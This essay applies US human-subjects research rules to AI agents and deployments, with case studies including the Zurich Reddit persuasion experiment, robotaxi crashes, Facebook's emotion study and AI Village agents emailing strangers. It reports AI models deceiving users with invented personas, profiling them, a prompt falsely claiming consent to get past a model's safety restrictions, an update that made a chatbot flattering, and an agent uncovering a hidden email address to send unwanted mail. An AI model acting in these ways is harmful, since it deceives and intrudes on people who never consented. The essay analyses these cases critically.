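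SACHRP came closer to the broad reading. Its first recommendation on AI, which it approved in July 2022 and HHS published, stated that researchers should treat people as human subjects if AI research involves their identifiable private information. In October it explained why. If a researcher collects photographs from websites to study human faces in general, the photographs are arguably not "about" the people in them, because the researcher does not want to learn anything about those individuals. The same question already arises with samples that a laboratory collects to establish the normal range for a test. SACHRP concluded that a separate inquiry into whether identifiable private information is about someone "was not the intent of the regulatory language" and would make decisions about exemptions more burdensome for no good reason.

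On this view, the words "about whom" add very little in cases of private information, although the definition applies them there. The view also does not settle cases of contact, because SACHRP was answering a question about private information and noted that "about whom" would still apply when a laboratory collects samples directly from people. The shop owners' replies reach the lab through contact, so SACHRP's answer may not cover them.

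### Exemptions

A study with human subjects may still be exempt. The rule lists eight exempt categories, and several could cover work on AI. Comparing teaching methods in an ordinary school is exempt if it is unlikely to harm pupils' learning, and this exemption might cover a trial of an AI tutor. Federal projects to evaluate public benefit programmes are exempt if the agency first lists them on a public website. An agency might therefore not need to ask an ethics committee before trying out an AI agent that handles benefit claims.

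The most important exemption for AI covers secondary research, which reuses information that someone collected for another purpose. Such research is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the investigator records it in a form that does not readily identify people, never contacts them and does not re-identify them. SACHRP thought that this exemption covered much AI research, which it called "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved. People who post on social media may not expect researchers to use their posts, and patients have to give doctors information to get care. Researchers who combine several datasets can also often identify the people in them.

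Agents that talk to people fit the exemptions less easily. Surveys, interviews and observations of public behaviour are exempt under certain conditions, but bargaining with someone is none of these. The rule also exempts "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone. Its examples include having people play an online game or decide how to share a small sum of money. But the subject must agree in advance, and if the researchers intend to deceive her about the study, she must also agree to be deceived. An agent that approaches people who have never heard of the study cannot meet this condition.

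Kaushik and colleagues hold that only an ethics committee, not the researchers themselves, can certify a study as exempt. The rule expressly requires a committee's involvement for only some of the exempt categories, so institutions may have more discretion than Kaushik and colleagues suggest.

### One agent and 1,000 shop owners

The table applies the tests to four uses of the negotiating agent. A university lab with a federal grant runs three of them. A coffee wholesaler runs the fourth, the sales campaign, with its own money.

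| Use of the agent | Does the rule bind the institution? | Is it research? | Are the owners human subjects? | Is it exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab studies how well the agent bargains | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Probably not |
| The lab studies how the owners respond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The wholesaler sells coffee | No | No | No | Does not arise |
| The lab has the agent read only public records | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Often, if they are subjects |

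When the lab studies the agent, the shop owners are part of the test environment under the narrow reading, because the lab wants to learn about a program and the prices in their replies are facts about shops. The lab can then send the messages without asking a committee. Under the broad reading, each owner is a subject because she has communicated with the investigators through their agent and the lab uses her replies. A committee must then approve the study, and the lab needs her consent unless the committee waives it.

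The broad reading is more convincing here than for labelling data. Whether a word is a noun doesn't depend on who labels it, but an agent's success at bargaining consists partly of what other people do. If the lab reports that its agent obtained an average discount of 8%, it is also reporting that shop owners conceded an average of 8%.

The argument about crowdworkers does not apply to a real shop owner either. A colleague playing a shop owner would be a member of the research team, but unlike a real owner, she would know about the test and would not be bargaining with her own money. A real owner also has no employment contract with the lab, so if she is not a subject, employment law will not protect her instead. If the lab keeps her name next to a remark about her husband's illness, it has identifiable private information about the couple, which SACHRP considers enough to make them subjects.

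If the lab instead studies the owners, it might sign half of the messages with a man's name and half with a woman's, then compare the discounts. The owners are subjects on either reading, because the lab analyses their behaviour to learn how people like them respond. Yet an individual owner might receive the same message and run the same risk as in the study of the agent. Her status has changed because of what the lab wants to learn from her answer.

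The rule does not cover the wholesaler, both because it has no federal support and because it wants sales rather than knowledge. Its agent may mislead the owners far more than the lab's does, but they would have to rely on commercial law for protection. If the wholesaler keeps the messages to improve the agent, this might count as research under SACHRP's argument about tools for wider use, but the rule still would not bind the wholesaler. If the wholesaler later gives the messages to the lab, the lab's use of them is secondary research, which is exempt as long as the lab records nothing that readily identifies the owners, does not contact them and does not re-identify anyone.

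In the last case, the agent reads business registers, published price lists and court judgments. Because it contacts nobody and the information is public, the owners are usually not subjects. The exception comes from the word "generates", which regulators added to the definition in the 2018 version of the rule. The agent might combine late accounts with a court judgment and infer that a named owner is close to bankruptcy. A committee could reasonably doubt whether this inference is private information, because the owner never gave it to anyone and the agent did not observe her in private. SACHRP worried about such inferences and asked whether researchers could avoid the rules by reconstructing sensitive facts about people to create "virtual subjects", even though the work would not differ meaningfully from research on identifiable data. If the inference counts as private, the exemption for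 publicly available information fits it badly, because nobody has published the owner's financial trouble.

### Splitting one study into two

Whether research needs review can also depend on how researchers divide the work. Kaushik and colleagues describe datasets whose makers collected text from crowdworkers, trained models on it, and released it with anonymous codes in place of names. Another team later used the codes to study the workers, and trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. A single team that did all of this would have needed review. With the work divided, the makers may not have needed it because they analysed nothing about the workers, and the later team may not have needed it because it contacted nobody and had no names.

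The lab could do the same with the shop owners. On the narrow reading, it could run the negotiations as a study of the agent and publish them without names. Another team could then use the published negotiations to find out which owners give in to pressure. No committee would have considered whether the agent treated the owners decently. Removing the names protects the owners from later embarrassment but doesn't change how the agent treated them.

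Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the verbs in the rule, so that anyone who collects information through contact and releases it for others to analyse would need approval first. They acknowledge that this would not cover a lab that keeps the data and analyses it under a second protocol. For such cases, they suggest that committees review a portfolio of related studies together. This would be difficult in AI research, where people often collect the data first and think of questions afterwards. The lab would have to declare questions it had not yet thought of, or return to the committee for each new one.

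### Effects that a committee may not weigh

When a study requires full review, the committee must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. In making this judgement, it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)).

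It is sensible to prevent an ethics committee from rejecting a study because of how its findings might later be used. A study of memory might one day help advertisers manipulate people, but a committee has no special ability to predict such uses. If it could reject a study because of them, it would be deciding what the public may know. A committee is better placed to judge what will happen to the people in the study.

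PRIM&R's Hurley argues that the clause works badly for AI because the most serious risk usually falls on the people the system is later used on. She cites a 2017 study in which researchers claimed to have trained a program to recognise sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics feared that repressive governments could use such a program against gay people, most of whom would not have been in the training data. Under the clause, a committee could count the knowledge as a benefit but not this use of it as a risk.

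SACHRP found the same imbalance in the rules on consent. Researchers must disclose a study's benefits to subjects "or to others", but they need to disclose only its risks to subjects. A consent form for a study of an AI tool can therefore describe the good the tool may do for everyone without mentioning the harm it may do to groups outside the study.

The clause may be narrower than committees assume. It concerns long-range effects, and a company could plausibly start using the finished agent on shop owners a week after the study ends. The clause also does not prevent a committee from considering how the agent treats the owners during the study, if they are subjects. But SACHRP expected most committees to read it as excluding harms to groups from profiling or from the reinforcement of existing bias. If the owners are not subjects, the requirement to weigh risks does not cover them, because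 it mentions only risks to subjects. The rule mentions other people in one place, where it requires prompt reports of unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others", but such reports come only after something has gone wrong.

SACHRP recommended that HHS issue guidance under which the department itself would consider the expected benefits and harms to groups when deciding whether to fund AI research. It did not ask for the clause to be removed. The guidance would give the question to a body that already makes policy decisions, but it would not affect research without federal funding.

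### Other definitions, and who could change this one

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products in the United States, has its own research rules, which also bind private companies. Under its device rules, a subject is anyone who takes part in an investigation, either as a control or by having the device used on them or their specimen. This definition omits the words "about whom", so if a company tests a program that reads tissue slides, the people who provided the tissue can be subjects even though the company wants to learn only about the program. A negotiating agent is not a medical device, but a similar definition would make the shop owners' position clearer, since it is natural to say that the lab uses the agent on them. People could still dispute whether someone who knows nothing about a study takes part in it.

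Canada's research policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, defines participants as people whose data, biological materials or responses to a researcher's interventions, stimuli or questions are relevant to answering the research question. The owners' responses are clearly relevant to how well the agent bargains, so the owners would be participants even in a study of the agent. The policy excludes people who merely provide information about their organisation in the ordinary course of their work. That exception might cover an owner who sends her standard price list, but it is harder to apply to an owner whose reactions to bargaining tactics the lab is measuring. The Canadian definition therefore handles "about whom" better than the American one. The policy still does not apply to the wholesaler, because it binds institutions funded by Canada's federal research agencies.

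American regulators could resolve the dispute by issuing guidance. Kaushik and colleagues requested it from the Office for Human Research Protections, the part of HHS that oversees ethics committees. But the office has had only about 10 staff since spring 2025, compared with about 40 at full staffing, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. SACHRP, the committee that used to advise the office, was terminated on 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*.

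New regulations are possible but take a long time to make. The FDA proposed changes to its rules on human subjects in the Federal Register (2022), after Congress had told HHS to harmonise them with the Common Rule as far as possible. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports that the FDA never finalised the proposal. The report also lists as an open question whether the Common Rule sufficiently protects people whose identifiable private information researchers use to develop AI.

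HHS is considering a revision of the Common Rule. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* mentions clearer terminology and wider exemptions for certain low-risk research. Clearer terminology could settle who is a subject when a lab studies an agent. But if regulators treat exchanging emails about prices as low-risk, a wider exemption could remove the shop owners' protection even if they count as subjects.

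## Consent, deception and risk in the Reddit persuasion experiment

People can go unprotected even when they are plainly human subjects. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, to test whether the comments would change people's minds. The researchers contacted the users and analysed how they reacted, so the users would count as subjects on either reading of the American definition. An ethics committee had reviewed the plan and identified its main faults, but the researchers went ahead without correcting them.

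### Thirty-four accounts

Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the forum had 3.8 million users. A user posts an opinion, invites others to argue against it, and awards a "delta" to any comment that changes her mind. The forum's rules ban AI-generated comments. The researchers ran 34 accounts without revealing that language models wrote the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined the archive that the forum's moderators later released, which contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. Some news reports put the number of comments above 1,700.

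For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, another model compared them in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. Some replies were generic. For others, a model read the user's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could appeal to someone like them. The rest came from a model further trained on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers said they reviewed every comment by hand. If they did so before posting, the accounts were not autonomous in the strict sense, because a person approved each comment.

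Many of the comments included invented biographical details. Under a post about sexual violence against men, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Another argued "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

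In a draft they have since withdrawn, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, object that the researchers did not control for trolls, deleted posts, other bots or the way the forum rewards comments. Some of the users counted as persuaded may have been bots.

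### What the committee approved and what it advised

The plan went to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. It was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform the participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke the forum's rules and did not tell its users about the experiment until it was over.

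The scope of the committee's approval is less clear. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the study. Alpert and Adams write that this approval covered arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised replies without asking the committee again. If they are right, no committee considered the profiling used to personalise those replies.

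The committee could not enforce its advice. The university told Research Live that such assessments are recommendations and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. Swiss law requires an ethics committee's approval for research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, but a study of political persuasion hardly fits either category. Because the law reflects the medical origins of research ethics, the people on the forum had weaker protection than patients in a drug trial. Véliz wants companies to copy university committees that can block projects, a power the Zurich committee lacked.

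Even a binding refusal might not have stopped the experiment, because an ethics committee with power only over a university's staff loses that power when a researcher leaves. The lead researcher left the university in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, according to the university's account in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university concluded that the researchers alone were responsible. Yet its ethics commission issued the principal investigator a formal warning, the moderators reported. The canton's data protection commissioner, concerned about the profiling, first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

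The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators also asked the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks "minimal". Reddit's chief legal officer then announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish or make further use of the data, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews. Reddit's routine search for fake accounts had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure and led to the removal of 21 of the 34, by Alpert and Adams' count, which limited the experiment more than the ethics committee did.

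### When researchers may do without consent

Deceiving people in a study is different from studying them without consent. A psychologist may tell volunteers that a study is about how people read the news, and reveal only afterwards that some of the stories were false. These volunteers were deceived, but they had agreed to take part. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, misinformation researchers quoted by Swissinfo, think some studies would be impossible without such deception, because people who expect false stories read more suspiciously. But they also think participants must know from the outset that they are in a study. The Reddit users did not know this, and they were also told lies through the accounts.

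Research ethics does not forbid this in every case. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions under which an American ethics committee may waive consent:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The waiver will not adversely affect their rights and welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably carry out the research without it.
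4. Whenever appropriate, the subjects receive further relevant information afterwards.

The 2018 version of the Common Rule adds that researchers who use identifiable private information must be unable to do the study without the identifying details. These rules do not bind a Swiss university, but the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst uses similar tests in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. She would also ask whether the knowledge is worth the loss of consent and require permission from whoever looks after the community, as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils.

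The researchers' main defence was that the topic's "high societal importance" justified breaking the forum's rules. Importance is not one of the four American conditions for waiving consent, so an important study that poses more than minimal risk still needs consent. Hurst also asks about the value of the knowledge, but only as an additional requirement, so the defence still depends on the other conditions.

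The researchers argued that they could not practicably have asked for consent, because revealing that an AI wrote the comments would have made the study unfeasible. This is a good reason not to label each comment, but it doesn't justify failing to ask the moderators, who could have kept the secret. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderation team gladly helps researchers who approach it first. The moderators might well have refused this study, but a likely refusal can't make asking impracticable, or researchers could skip consent whenever they expected people to object.

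The condition about rights and welfare also counts against the study. The forum's ban on AI comments let people choose a place where they would argue with other people, and the researchers took that choice away. They also profiled some users. The prompt for this, which Alpert and Adams quote, falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and said that the model therefore need not worry about ethics or privacy. Alpert and Adams believe that the researchers wrote it to get around the models' safety restrictions. Whatever the motive, whoever wrote the prompt understood that consent affected whether the profiling was acceptable.

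### Whether the risk was minimal

Research poses minimal risk if its foreseeable harms are no more likely or severe than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The researchers could reasonably argue that most of their comments met this standard. People come to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their views, and a reply about public transport or roast chicken is unlikely to hurt anyone. The researchers also said that none of their comments had advocated harmful positions, in a Reddit comment reproduced in an article from The Atlantic on the AI Incident Database.

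Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. Users of this forum sometimes do, so her reason is not quite enough. A better reason is that someone who starts a thread about sexual violence may have suffered it. That person might tell an apparent fellow survivor things they have told few people, and later learn that they were confiding in a program strangers had set up to win an argument. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the label "low risk" and cited the forum's reaction as evidence of harm.

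The baseline for the risks of daily life should be the risks that people accept when they use a forum, and users who rely on a ban on AI comments have not accepted the risk of encountering them. A defender could reply that Reddit is already full of bots and invented stories, so one more adds nothing to those risks, but the same reasoning would allow researchers to defraud people wherever fraud is common.

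The researchers' own checking was meant to prevent harm. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis shows what got through it. They had a language model, Llama 3.3, label each comment for references to identity, for agreement and appeals to authority, and for cues that encourage hasty judgement. Two people checked 400 of the labels for such cues and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. This is probably an overestimate, because Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same sample to improve the model's instructions. The main results were:

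| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Appeal to an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Concession or partial agreement | 72.6% |
| Appeal to the writer's own experience | 64.7% |
| Reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Vivid cases used to suggest that something is common | 43.8% |
| Claim by the writer to an identity of its own | 42.9% |
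| Dismissal of contrary evidence | 24.4% |

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts relied on steady disagreement combined with signs of credibility. Earlier studies found that most human comments on the same forum make no claim to authority, but the comparison is rough because those comments came from other threads. The abstract also describes cues for biased thinking as present in the large majority of comments, although each cue appears in fewer than half of them. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which tactics earned deltas, so their figures do not explain why the accounts succeeded.

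Appeals to personal experience matter most for the question of consent. Readers can look up a law that a program cites, but their only reason to believe a first-hand story about a women's shelter is that the writer was there. Nobody was there, so the story is false evidence. If the labels are right, roughly two-thirds of the comments contained such an appeal. Most may have been trivial, since the count includes claims to work in technology as well as claims to have been raped. Still, the personas were clearly a regular feature of the experiment, and the people who read every comment for harm let them through. These reviewers seem to have looked for harmful opinions and ignored the harm in the deception itself.

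Sen and colleagues suggest comparing the experiment with medical challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. Those researchers must use the lowest dose that will answer the question. On Reddit, the equivalent would have been replies that didn't invent personal experiences or use profiles of the users. Such replies would still have broken the forum's rules, but the claim of minimal risk would have been much more plausible.

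### Debriefing

Debriefing means telling people after a study what the researchers hid from them and why. Hurst wants researchers to do this as soon as possible and to let participants withdraw their data. Debriefing can also undo some of the harm. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and the researchers gave corrections to people who had heard false claims. When the models argued for the theories, people believed them more, but the corrections reversed the effect.

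The Reddit researchers planned a "disclosure step", but they made the disclosure to the moderators. Users learned of the experiment from the moderators' post 40 days later, four or five months after the first comments. A public post does not reach people who have left the forum, and a user who sees it still has to find out whether one of the listed accounts had replied to her. Sen and colleagues note that debriefing is generally difficult in large or anonymous online studies. This is a reason for more caution at the start, since researchers who cannot reliably find people afterwards cannot count on correcting what they told them.

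### Studying persuasion with people who agreed

The moderators said the experiment was unnecessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. OpenAI recruited people to rate the arguments, according to Alpert and Adams. Ho reports that the Zurich researchers called earlier studies artificial and said people had to be unaware of the experiment.

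Later work shows how much researchers can learn from people who have agreed to take part. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 consenting people, who did not know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. In the first experiment, ordinary people shifted their partners' agreement with a policy by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. AI shifted it by 8.2 points more than that, so its total effect was nearly three times as large. This ratio is close to the lower end of the Reddit result, though the two studies measured persuasion differently. AI also beat champion debaters. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it, so its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies, which the Reddit experiment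 was not designed to show.

Researchers can also study hidden motives this way. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants consented to talk to an AI agent without knowing that it had an incentive to steer them. An ethics committee had approved the deception, and the researchers revealed it in a full debriefing at the end.

The complaint about artificial studies has some merit, however. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them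 by 0.36. Kalla concludes that survey experiments, which assign people to open persuasion, probably overstate the danger to democracy. The setting therefore matters, but Kalla could vary it with a chatbot built for the experiment, without sending bots into an existing community.

None of these studies reproduces a public forum, where people argue in front of an audience and can ignore a reply. With the moderators' permission, the Zurich team could have recruited volunteers who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from a program, without being told which ones. The volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual, making the results less natural, and everyone else who read or joined the same threads would still not have consented.

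## People affected by tests and deployments in which nobody is enrolled

The other readers of those threads would be bystanders, affected by a study without taking part in it. When a company or a hobbyist deploys an autonomous system in public, everyone affected may be a bystander, because nobody enrols. Research rules can fail to cover these people because the rules don't bind the institution, the activity isn't research, the information isn't "about" the person, or the harm is too remote for a committee to consider.

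### Website operators as sources of information

Two privacy laws, the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA, let people ask a business for the data it holds about them. Few websites publish details of how they handle such requests, so in 2021 a team from Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands set out to ask them by email. Teixeira, Mayer and Acar (2021) describe the process in *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation*. A program took websites from a list of popular sites and from datasets of sites that track visitors, looked for a contact address on each, and scored how likely the address was to be the right one. It sent nothing if the score was low, an email describing the study if the score was higher, and one or several emails from invented users if the score was among the highest. The team used invented users because it wanted to see how websites treat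 real people in different places.

The score also depended on a site's popularity and type, partly to spare sites that might struggle to reply. The honest emails caused trouble too. In one, sent on 14 December to the contact address of notmuch, a free email program, Princeton University (2021) told the developers that their website "may be required to implement" one or both laws. A volunteer can take such a message as the first step towards a complaint.

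Mayer, the principal investigator, wrote that he was dismayed that recipients had taken the emails for security risks or legal threats. The team stopped sending them on 15 December, and he apologised three days later. Teixeira and colleagues then told recipients to disregard the emails and deleted every response at the end of the month, so the study had taken up people's time without leaving any answers to analyse.

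Unlike most of the people in this section, the recipients could have been protected by an ethics committee. The team had described its methods to Princeton's institutional review board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research. According to the team, this was because the study was about websites' policies and practices, and because the emails did not ask for personally identifiable information. Since contact alone can make someone a subject, the decision depended on the first reason, which relies on the narrow reading of "about whom".

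That reading suits a large company, where a privacy office answers such emails as part of its job, much better than it suits a hobbyist's website. *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too*, a blog post about the study, objects that researchers and their reviewers seem to forget that the volunteers who run independent services are people. A person who runs a website alone may have no policy on data requests until one arrives, so the study would be measuring how she reacts to a legal question from a stranger. The same email can therefore be about an organisation at one address and about a person at another, but the board gave one answer for the whole study.

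The team compared its method to "secret shopper" studies, in which researchers pose as customers. The comparison is a good defence of the deception, because a company that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual. But it doesn't show that the recipients were not subjects, since secret shoppers also deal with people. Counting the recipients as subjects would not have ruled out the study, because a committee could have waived consent if it found the risk minimal. It might first have asked the team to leave out one-person sites or try the wording on a few volunteers.

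### Pedestrians as part of a road test

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to apply emergency braking if doing so could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone.

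Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. A few months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

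Nobody outside Uber had to approve the test. When the company began testing in Arizona, the state did not require an application. Under a new order, issued 17 days before the crash, the state asked developers for a written statement if their test cars had nobody inside. It had no process for checking these statements, and the request did not cover Uber's car, which had an operator. The federal vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to assess their own safety and publish the results, but it did not require or approve these assessments.

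The Common Rule did not bind Uber, which was testing its own product. If a university had tested the same car with a federal grant, the test would probably have counted as research, but Herzberg would probably still not have been a subject. The car's sensors recorded how she moved in a public street, which is not private information, and the engineers were studying the car.

One can also argue that the pedestrian hit by Uber's experimental car was a research subject. Sending the car down her street changed her surroundings, and the engineers needed to learn how pedestrians behave. Facts about what she did were also useful for improving the system. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict that someone outside a crosswalk might cross. In a simulation of the crash, Uber found that a later version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and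 avoided her. Even so, most committees would resist calling her a subject, because every driver, cyclist and pedestrian on the route would then be one too, and no investigator could ask them all for consent.

A camera in the car filmed the operator, who was paid to watch the road. If researchers had used the film to study how attention lapses in automated cars, she would have been a human subject under any reading of the rules. The rules could then have protected her but not the person crossing the road.

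The NTSB proposed something close to ethics review. It recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate the plan before the state issues a permit. The experts would assess the danger to people on the road without having to decide whether anyone was studying those people.

Robotaxis have since gone into ordinary use, which takes them further from the research rules. In 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, issued a software recall to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The cars had reportedly kept passing buses, and the investigation covered nearly 2,900 of the cars (International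 Business Times, 2026, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*).

The recall shows how much deployment can resemble a test. Engineers change the software, the cars drive among school buses, and any further violations show whether the change was good enough. A child getting off the bus is in much the same position as Herzberg was. Yet hardly anyone would call this research, because the cars are meant to carry passengers and the fix is meant to let them do so legally.

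Such vehicles still do not generally need prior approval. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. Tesla had certified the cars as meeting federal safety standards itself. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), so it was examining the evidence while the cars were already on the road. In October NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition offers three videos, but the speeding remains an allegation, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries.

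More rules may follow, as the Trump administration is working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). The department also wants to remove some old requirements, such as the one for a brake pedal (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). These measures are all part of vehicle law, which protects pedestrians whether or not anyone is doing research.

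### Users in a company's own experiments

A pedestrian barely meets the definition of a human subject, if at all, but the Facebook users in a famous experiment on emotions clearly met it and still went unprotected. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook ran it on 689,003 people during one week in January 2012. A program normally chose which of their friends' posts they saw. Facebook made it leave out a share of the posts with positive words for some users, and a share of those with negative words for others. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

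People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny, about a tenth of a percentage point or less. But an average over hundreds of thousands of people shows little about how the few who may have been depressed at the time were affected, and an ethics committee would probably have asked about them.

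The experiment meets every part of the definition. Facebook changed the users' surroundings, studied their reactions, and published the results in a scientific journal as a finding about human emotion. But whether the Common Rule applies also depends on which institution does the research. The journal's editors, in a statement of concern published after an outcry, noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, did have an ethics committee, but the committee decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results.

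The paper treats agreement to Facebook's terms of use as informed consent. That is hard to accept, because people who open an account don't learn from the terms that the company may try to alter their mood.

Facebook's experiment also affected people whose reactions nobody measured. If a user wrote about her new baby, the program might have hidden the post from a friend who was in the experiment. She would have lost a reader, although the friend could still have found the post on the user's page. The researchers analysed the friend's words rather than hers, so even a university committee might not have counted her as a subject.

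The legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer has defended company experiments against the criticism this one drew. She argues that few people object when a company changes its product for everyone without measuring the effects. If the company first tries the change on some users and compares them with the rest, people accuse it of treating users as guinea pigs, even though fewer people are exposed and the company learns whether the change does harm. Meyer calls this inconsistency the "A/B illusion", after A/B testing, the industry's term for comparing two versions of a product.

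The argument is strong when a company would be willing to give either of two versions to everyone and doesn't know which is better, but weaker when the company picks a version because it may be worse for people. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid disclosed that it had told some badly matched pairs that they were an excellent match, to see whether they would get on. No dating site would want to give all its users false scores, so the users in the test bore a risk that the company would not have imposed on everyone.

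A product test can also expose people to harm that it isn't designed to detect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. People tend to like flattery, so the users' approval was poor evidence that the update was safe for someone who asked whether to stop taking her medicine. A committee reviewing the trial might have noticed this, but no rule required such a review. It is debatable whether the trial was research, because OpenAI was trying to improve one product, though for far more people than took part.

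### Strangers contacted by software agents

Some deployments affect people who, unlike users of ChatGPT or Facebook, never chose the product. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent from AI Village emailed the software developer Rob Pike, who had nothing to do with the project. The charity Sage runs AI Village, where AI agents, each with its own computer and email account, work towards goals that the organisers set. That week's goal was to do random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the organisers' opening message, which told the agents that an act counted only if they got confirmation that the person appreciated it.

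The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed how Claude Opus 4.5 reached Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. GitHub, where many programmers publish their work, lets people hide their email addresses, but the agent found Pike's by adding a few characters to the web address of one of his code changes. It then wrote six paragraphs of praise. Pike replied furiously in public, and Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, answered the email he received with the single word "Stop."

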